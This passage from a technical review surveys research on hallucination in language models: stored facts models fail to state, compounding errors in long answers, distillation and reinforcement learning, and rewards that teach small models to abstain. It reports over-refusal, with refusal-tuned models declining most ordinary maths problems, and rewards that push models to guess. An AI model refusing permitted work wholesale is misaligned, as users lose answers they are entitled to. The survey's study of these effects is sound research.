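The rise from 16% to 47% is real, but most of it isn't evidence that the models knew the answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a correct first token and then continued with something else. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith. Only the cases in which the first token was wrong resemble the cathedral example. As a share of all questions, these cases are slightly rarer in the largest model of each family than in the 8B or 9B model.

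Even the strict cases are weak evidence of knowledge. Yeom and colleagues compared them with right answers that also had a probability of at least 0.2 on the correct concept, and describe the two groups as matched. But in Qwen3.5 9B, the correct concept's total probability averaged about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79 for the right answers. A model that gives the right answer a 26% chance and another answer a higher chance should choose the other answer, and will often be wrong. When the researchers chose the answer with the highest total probability across its spellings, they corrected only 2.4% of the strict failures in Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% in Qwen2.5 72B.

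The post-training result matters more for calibration. Within the strict failures, the probability of the wrong token rose with size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In the base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Ordinary post-training seems to make large models more confident when they are wrong, so confidence training may have to correct more in a large model than in a small one. The Qwen comparison is imperfect because the 72B model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones.

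### Answers that researchers can decode but models don't give

Ruscio and Thompson looked for the same kind of failure in small models, using questions about rarer subjects. They tried to read the right first token from the middle layers just before the model began its answer, and they did this in three ways. The first applies the model's own output step to a middle layer. The second translates that layer into the form of the last one, then applies the output step. The third is a small classifier trained to pick out right answers. They counted a failure as readable if the right token scored higher than up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

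In eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 23% to 43% of failures were readable, depending on the model and the method. A classifier trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%, about what random guessing among nine candidates would give. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the set of "known" facts depends heavily on the method used.

Varying the prompt's format gave better evidence of stored facts. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format produced the right answer and another didn't. The researchers copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network, and let the model finish. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question.

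So small models do fail to state some facts they have stored, but the claim holds only for the first token of the answer. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers, the first token came out right in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The edit also requires knowing the answer in advance. An earlier version of the paper had distorted figures because it applied one processing step twice, and the corrected version withdraws the conclusion that models fall into two types.

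Size made little difference to how many failures were readable. Across five Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 27% to 33% of failures were readable with the first method and 25% to 28% with the classifier. These results don't support the idea that larger models are especially prone to failing to produce facts they have stored. They also mean that even a very small model has some stored knowledge that blanket abstention would leave unused.

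### Whether errors snowball faster in larger models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes the boldest claim against large models, that their mistakes compound faster. The study had 11 Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, write long answers. The topics came from FActScore (which asks for biographies), the open-domain prompts of LongFact++, and things people had asked chatbots about. For the first two sets, Claude used web search to judge whether each claim was supported. Chakrabarti then estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The end rates in the table are calculated from these two figures and are approximate, because the figures come from different statistical fits.

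| Model | Biographies, start | Relative rise | End | LongFact++, start | Relative rise | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.0% | 2% | 99% | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.5% | 39% | 92% | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 63% | 69% | 21.2% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.8% | 230% | 45% | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The relative rise in unsupported claims is far larger for larger models, but some of that growth is almost inevitable, because a model that starts with 97% of its claims unsupported can get at most about 3% worse in relative terms. On LongFact++, the rise is 23 percentage points for the 4B model and 17 for the 32B model. On biographies, it is 26 and 32. Larger models still end up with far fewer unsupported claims than small ones, so the paper's title overstates the result.

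A second analysis is more persuasive. Chakrabarti compared the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one with the chance after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in Qwen3 0.6B to 1.71 in Qwen3 8B. The chance after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%, and the chance after an unsupported one from about 80% to about 50%. This ratio is subject to the same ceiling, but the odds ratio isn't, and it also rises, from about 1.4 to 2.4. An unsupported claim therefore does predict another more strongly in the larger model. Some of this may reflect topics on which the model knows little, although the pattern held when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim.

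To test whether the first error causes the later ones, Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference while a smaller one wrote. When the two disagreed sharply, the method lowered the probability of words with unusually large disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The stronger model's knowledge may account for some of that improvement, since the method uses that model to decide which words are suspect. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper bound rather than a usable remedy, and the paper reports no human check of Claude's verdicts.

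## Reasoning training and distillation

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes at great length. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On a question about an obscure fact, this reasoning might help a small model recall the answer or make it more likely to invent one.

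### How developers make a small reasoning model

Distillation takes the least compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 worked answers, then used ordinary next-word training to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on those answers.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the answers. One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage *A* that compares its reward *R* with the rewards of the whole group:

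$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

A right answer usually gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Developers can also combine the two by fine-tuning a model on some long reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard method for flagship models, including R1. It classes the Qwen3 models with fewer than 32 billion parameters as distilled.

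Distillation could increase fabrication because the teacher knows more than the student. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. If its reasoning trace names the director of an obscure film, fine-tuning trains a 7-billion-parameter student to write that name even though the student doesn't know who directed the film. The student may then learn to name directors for other films when it doesn't know them either.

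Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess if the reward treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. For example, a model might answer a birthday question eight times, giving six wrong dates, one correct date by luck and one "I don't know". The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.6, while "I don't know" and each wrong date get −0.4, so training makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. Most of the training problems come from mathematics, programming and science, so the habit would have to carry over to questions about birthdays.

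Long chains of reasoning add another risk under either method. If one factual step in fifty is false, a chain of five such steps contains an error about 10% of the time, and a chain of fifty about 64% of the time. These errors will make a smaller share of final answers wrong, because the model may correct the error or not rely on that step.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the risk from new facts on its own. They used Google's PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes, and questions made from Wikidata triples. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown, including the location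 of a place called Benedict (Hubbard County).

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving those facts out of the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test. A linear formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy:

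$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has fitted only the known half should score about 41%, and one that has fitted both halves should score about 36%.

Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions whose answers it had reliably known before, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes on reliably known facts.

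#### Where the forgetting comes from

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three small non-reasoning models, Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts that the models had recalled every time before training. Some runs updated only part of the network. Attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy after training.

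| Layers updated | New facts | Known facts in training set | Known facts not in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the training set | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The model forgot about one in six of the old facts when it learned the new ones. Updating only the attention layers prevented most of this forgetting, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

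In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, taken after one pass over known facts. Training penalises the student for moving away from that copy's word probabilities. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible explanations for the forgetting: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, it runs out of capacity, or new facts overwrite old ones about similar things. To tell these apart, they taught a model up to a million invented places and the country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

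Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak. The same number of codes lowered it by at most 4 points, although the model had learned both sets perfectly. If the model had simply run out of capacity, both sets should have caused similar losses. With 10,000 places, realistic names lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. Replacing one piece of each name with a fragment of a code reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8. Pure codes caused a loss of 2.1 points.

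This is strong evidence that overlap causes the forgetting, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning also makes a model guess more. The test questions covered only facts that the models had known, and a tendency to guess would show up on facts they had never known.

Kaplan and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for when a model forgets a stored fact:

$$\Pr[\text{forget}]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

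The function *g* decreases as its argument increases. The margin *m* is the stored answer's lead over its closest rival, η is the training step size, *S* is the total overlap between the new subjects and the stored one, and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a subject.

If the rule holds, models should lose rare facts most easily, because a fact that appeared only a few times in training probably has a small margin. Small models should also forget more, because they usually have a smaller *d*. The same overlap would cause twice the disturbance in a model with a quarter of the *d*. Neither prediction has direct support yet, since the tests used only facts the model knew reliably, and the researchers describe their account as qualitative.

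Ordinary fine-tuning data does less harm. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the problem by changing the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of limiting fine-tuning to what the model already knows, and cites studies that found the same problem in long answers and general instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a few known facts late in training, which is simpler than checking every example.

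Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues trained models on a teacher's reasoning, so their results show only that distillation could damage a student's knowledge. The damage in practice depends on how many unfamiliar facts the teacher's text contains and how thoroughly the student learns them.

### R1's students on three hallucination tests

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares models before and after reasoning training on three tests: TruthfulQA; HalluQA, which has 450 questions in Chinese; and a part of HaluEval with 10,000 questions, for each of which the model must pick the correct one of two answers. The table gives the share of untruthful answers or wrong choices, calculated from the scores in the paper's main comparison, which leaves out the original Qwen2.5 14B.

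| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.3% | 61.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled from R1 | 93.1% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 73.6% | 63.3% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from R1 | 91.2% | 85.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled from R1 | 81.8% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from R1 | 80.3% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 47.0% | 29.4% | 40.9% |
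| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.8% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Distillation raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's hallucination rate by 27 to 30 points on every test. R1's rates were 8 to 19 points higher than those of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Larger distilled Qwen models had lower rates than smaller ones. Li and Ng also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter pair and report that hallucination rose dramatically across the three tests after this kind of training.

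The HaluEval error rates can't be a simple measure of fabrication. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, but the distilled 7B model was wrong 88.4% of the time, and even the original Qwen did worse than chance. Missing knowledge can't explain an error rate as high as the distilled model's. Either that model systematically preferred false answers or, more probably, many of its replies contained no usable choice. The prompt required the final answer inside special tags, and a model that loses track during a long chain of reasoning may never write them.

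None of the three tests consists of rare facts. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and HaluEval supplies the right answer. TruthfulQA also counts a refusal as truthful, so a model that attempts more questions can score worse without knowing any less.

In the same table, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had lower rates than GPT-4o on all three tests (for example, 37.6% against 41.0% on TruthfulQA), so reasoning training does not always lead to a higher rate.

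#### Tests of the false-step explanation

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in its reasoning. In other cases, R1 reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match, or found the right answer and then rejected it. Because the sample includes only cases where R1 did worse, it doesn't measure how often reasoning led R1 to the right answer on questions that V3 got wrong.

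They also changed the reward to score each sentence of the model's reasoning. A checking model compares the sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they are unrelated. Training then encourages true sentences and discourages false ones, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

This cut the base Qwen2.5 7B model's rate from 61.8% to 41.6% on TruthfulQA and from 52.0% to 17.0% on HaluEval. Ordinary GRPO on the same data did clearly worse on HaluEval, so familiarity with the answer format can't explain the whole gain. The experiment is the best evidence that false steps cause some of the wrong answers, but its training questions came with source passages, which are often unavailable for obscure subjects.

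Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. If a model has a small probability *p* of answering correctly and only right answers earn a reward, the training signal is usually zero and occasionally large. They say that this signal's variance is extremely high, but their formula for it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when *p* is small. The ratio of the noise to the average signal, √((1 − *p*)/*p*), does grow as *p* falls, and is about 10 when *p* is 1%.

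A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no training signal from reinforcement learning, including GRPO. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. This explains why reinforcement learning may fail to correct a confident error about an obscure fact, but not why a model would lose facts it could state before.

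### Distillation and reinforcement learning compared

Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA to measure how each training method affected recall. A second model, Qwen3 32B, graded the answers. The table shows accuracy without and with reasoning training.

| Starting model | Method | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
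| Qwen2.5 14B | Distillation | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Distillation | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| MiMo 7B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| GLM-4 9B | Both | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
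| GLM-4 32B | Both | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |

Models that had both kinds of training improved slightly on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. On TriviaQA, distillation from R1 hurt the 8-billion-parameter Llama far more than the 70-billion-parameter one. On SimpleQA, the smaller model lost almost half of its right answers and the larger lost under a quarter. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' rule, but two models are too few to confirm it.

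These accuracy figures don't show how often a model fabricated, because refusals, unfinished answers and invented names all count as failures. The comparison is also loose, because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models themselves, and the combined method appears only in models from large developers with the resources to prepare data carefully and train for a long time. For the 9-billion-parameter GLM, they had to use a chat model as the baseline because the developer hadn't released the base model.

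The pure reinforcement-learning models matter least to ordinary users, since developers mostly use them to generate training data for other models.

#### Repetition and lost answers

Some of the failures were breakdowns in reasoning. The Qwen2.5 7B model trained only by reinforcement learning, when asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, repeated one invented quotation until it ran out of space. A distilled Qwen model reasoned that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers and then answered Fred Hager. (The band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the benchmark's own answer, Keppard, looks wrong too.)

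In the reinforcement-learning model, 14.7% of the wrong TriviaQA answers involved repetition and 4.3% involved a mismatch between the working and the answer. Together these errors affect at most 12% of all questions, so they can't account for the whole 20-point fall in accuracy. The original Qwen models showed neither problem.

Large changes to a model's parameters don't explain the losses either. Average parameter values moved about seven times as far in the 32-billion-parameter GLM model as in Qwen3 14B, yet GLM improved. They moved least in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which lost 20 points. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that penalising the overall size of parameter changes barely reduced forgetting.

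#### Confidence after reasoning training

Yao and colleagues also asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. ECE rose from about 0.11 to 0.18 in Qwen3 14B after distillation. It rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen after reinforcement learning, and fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in the 32-billion-parameter GLM after both kinds of training.

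If Qwen3 14B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 72% to 81% while its accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points. Reasoning seems to have made its answers more consistent but not much more accurate, which would mislead anyone who treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign that they are correct.

The paper also concludes that the distilled and reinforcement-learning models lost information about their uncertainty from their internal states. But nine of the ten accuracies it reports for the classifier applied to those states are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. The table probably contains an error, and the conclusion needs new evidence.

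### Size and training in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's figures separate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI (2025) published results for o3 and o4-mini in April, and the gpt-oss model card followed in August. Both test models without web access on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions answered wrongly. The guess rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

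| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | Guess rate | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 98% | 15.5% | 53.2% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 94% | 29.8% | 49.1% | 70% |
| o4-mini (August) | 23.4% | 75.0% | 98% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 56% |
| o4-mini (April) | 20% | 79% | 99% | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 59% | 33% | 80% |
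| o1 | 47% | 44% | 83% | 47% | 16% | 30% |

Comparing the two gpt-oss models comes close to isolating the effect of size, because OpenAI describes the same pretraining data and post-training for both, with reinforcement learning similar to o3's. The models have 20.9 and 116.8 billion parameters. The smaller one is above the usual cut-off for a small model but runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

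On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's error share is 13.2 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's. The formula used for AA-Omniscience attributes 9.7 points of that gap to missing knowledge and 3.5 to more guessing. On PersonQA the gap is only 4.1 points, because missing knowledge adds 9.5 points but the smaller model's lower guess rate removes 5.4. OpenAI says that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Its figures support the claim about knowledge on both tests, but they show no consistent effect of size on guessing.

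o3 differs from o1 mostly in that it guesses more, though OpenAI doesn't publish either model's size. o3 got more questions right on both tests and also more wrong. On PersonQA, its error share was 17 points higher. Its greater knowledge should have lowered that share by about 7 points, and the extra guessing added about 24. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said that finding the cause would take more research.

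A reward that favoured guesses could explain that pattern, but OpenAI tested no explanation, and many other things could have changed between the two models. Reasoning training doesn't necessarily lead to a high guess rate, since GPT-5 mini with reasoning has a far lower one on SimpleQA.

The two entries for o4-mini are a reason not to read much into small differences. Its PersonQA accuracy is the same in both cards, but its error share fell from 48% to 36%. According to the April card, figures for live models may vary slightly between versions. The 12-point drop is three times the PersonQA gap between the two gpt-oss models.

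### Thinking switched on and off

Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off. Comparing the two modes of one such model rules out differences in training, because both modes use the same parameters. Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B this way and found that reasoning raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA and from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA. The TriviaQA gain, measured over 17,944 questions, is too large to be due to chance. The SimpleQA gain is less certain, because it is at best about twice its standard error.

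Reasoning also helped in more recent comparisons, at least in large models. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 tests of long answers, GPT-5 fabricated less with reasoning on, and so did GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

Neither these models nor Qwen3 32B is small. The closest small example is the 9-billion-parameter GLM, which improved by 1.0 points on SimpleQA and 2.4 on TriviaQA, but its reasoning and ordinary versions are separate models.

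Yao and colleagues suggest that thinking helps because the model writes down related knowledge before answering, much as someone trying to name a film's director might first recall its cast and country. Kaplan and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers as evidence that reasoning can sometimes draw out knowledge that a model has stored but doesn't state. Ruscio and Thompson found that small models fail to produce some facts they have stored, so reasoning might help them in this way.

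A model can't work out a birthday it never stored by reasoning through related facts. For such a question, reasoning can help only if the model concludes that it doesn't know. Models differ in whether they reach that conclusion, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's models differed in this way on Fan and colleagues' short questions.

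## Training a small model to abstain

Next-word training leaves a model inclined to supply a plausible date, and later training can either strengthen that habit or weaken it, depending on how it scores an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

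which is positive only when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is zero when λ = 0, 50% when λ = 1, and 75% when λ = 3. At a threshold of zero, even a blind guess at a birthday is worth making. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when λ = 1 and loses 0.6 when λ = 3. This is the quiz rule from the discussion of confidence rewards, written in terms of the penalty instead of the threshold.

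Kalai and colleagues compared two small-tier OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and which one scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The scores below are in points per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
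| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini leads only if wrong answers are nearly free. Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts GPT-5 mini ahead. At λ = 1 GPT-5 mini still does slightly worse than a model that refuses everything, because only 46% of the answers it gives are right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add penalties to the main benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests have little influence beside hundreds of tests that count only accuracy.

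Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough to make models abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) asked 11 frontier models mathematics, medicine and science questions, told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and let them abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At 100 points per error, that is a net loss of about 9 points per question.

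### Refusal data

An older approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of refusal. In R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, developers find training questions the model gets wrong and change the target answers to "I don't know". Microsoft also trained phi-4, its 14-billion-parameter model, to decline questions like those in SimpleQA.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, rebuilt R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. Fabrication fell sharply, but so did the number of right answers. On grade-school mathematics, which the training data didn't cover, the tuned model abstained on 91.3% of problems, and its share of solved problems fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw the same thing when they applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy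 on ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

Fine-tuning of this kind seems to teach a model to say "I don't know" more reliably than it teaches when to say it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of the answers in a training set with "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, this gave 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 21% right and 34% wrong when they started from R-Tuning. The researchers think R-Tuning did worse because about 60% of its labels were refusals, and the later training couldn't undo the habit of refusing.

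### Scoring a group of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels fixed in advance, because the model's own attempts show whether it can answer. In the earlier example of eight answers to a birthday question, six were wrong, one was right by luck and one was "I don't know". When only right answers earned a reward, GRPO gave the abstention an advantage of −0.4, the same as a wrong date.

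A ternary reward gives 1 to the right date, 0 to the abstention and −1 to each wrong date. The group's mean reward is then −0.625 and its standard deviation is 0.70. The resulting advantages are +2.3 for the right date, +0.9 for the abstention and −0.5 for each wrong date, so training now makes abstaining more likely. The table shows the same calculation for two other groups.

| Group of eight answers | Advantage, right | Advantage, abstention | Advantage, wrong |
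|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | +2.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +0.7 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| No right, 1 abstention, 7 wrong | – | +2.6 | −0.4 |

Abstaining earns zero reward, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% confidence threshold for λ = 1, with confidence estimated from eight samples.

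### Results with small open-weight models

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention and guess rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Guess rate |
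|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 78.9% | 11.3% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reward for right answers only | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 46.6% | 33.5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 100% |
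| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 30% |

The ternary reward cut Llama's wrong answers by 33 percentage points and its right answers by about one point. Qwen's right answers dropped by 4 points, or nearly a fifth. The fall from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's abstract comes from runs where Llama's prompt included retrieved documents, so it doesn't measure recall.

Wei and colleagues' main score is right answers minus wrong ones. Qwen's score rose from −38.7 to 5.7. Refusing every question would have raised it to 0, so only the last 5.7 points, about an eighth of the improvement, required judgement about which questions to answer. The researchers also checked for over-refusal on grade-school mathematics, where the trained model solved 84.6% of the problems and abstained on 2.7%.

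#### Checking answers against web pages

*TruthRL*'s questions cover a mixture of subjects. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on real chatbot requests without reference answers, and collected web pages for each request in advance. Qwen3 32B then compared each reply with the most relevant passages and gave it 1 if nothing in it contradicted them and 0 otherwise.

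"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. By the threshold argument, a model that maximized only this reward would decline to answer any question it wasn't certain about. The training limited this in two ways. Like most reinforcement learning on language models, it subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities (an anchor), and the researchers stopped it if the model's score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

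On PopQA, the share of questions the 8-billion-parameter model answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The abstract describes this as "44.4% fewer incorrect answers", but the fall is 44.4 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. The model abstained on 55.2% of the questions, up from about 8%, and its right answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%. If it had chosen the extra abstentions at random, it would have lost about 10 points of right answers instead of 2.4, so it has some ability to tell what it doesn't know. Of the questions it answered, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

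Training also caused little forgetting. When prompted to give its best guess every time, the model scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

#### Larger penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty λ on tasks that need reasoning more than recall. They tested Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. When trained with λ = 0, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

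They then trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics. Between λ = 0 and λ = 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. By subtraction, right answers fell from 88.6% to about 62.9%. The more cautious model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, so it is better only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A puzzle's difficulty is also visible in its text, for example in a longer list of characters, while the difficulty of a question about an obscure person usually isn't, so a model may find it harder to be this selective about facts.

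### Less knowledge, more pressure to abstain

Under the scoring rule with λ = 1, a model that answers every question and gets 10% right scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points per question on average. A model that gets 30% right scores −0.4, and one that gets 60% right scores +0.2. Refusing every question scores 0, so the less a small model knows, the more it gains by becoming generally reluctant to answer.

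Ideally, the model would learn to refuse the 90% of questions it can't answer and still answer the other 10%. But training can raise the score much sooner by making the model less likely to answer in general than by teaching it to tell the two groups apart. If that happens in practice, the same reward should make a less knowledgeable model abstain more and lose a larger share of its right answers.

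In a January 2026 study, Jha and colleagues trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Right answers earned 1, wrong answers earned −1, and abstaining earned *r*, which they varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%.

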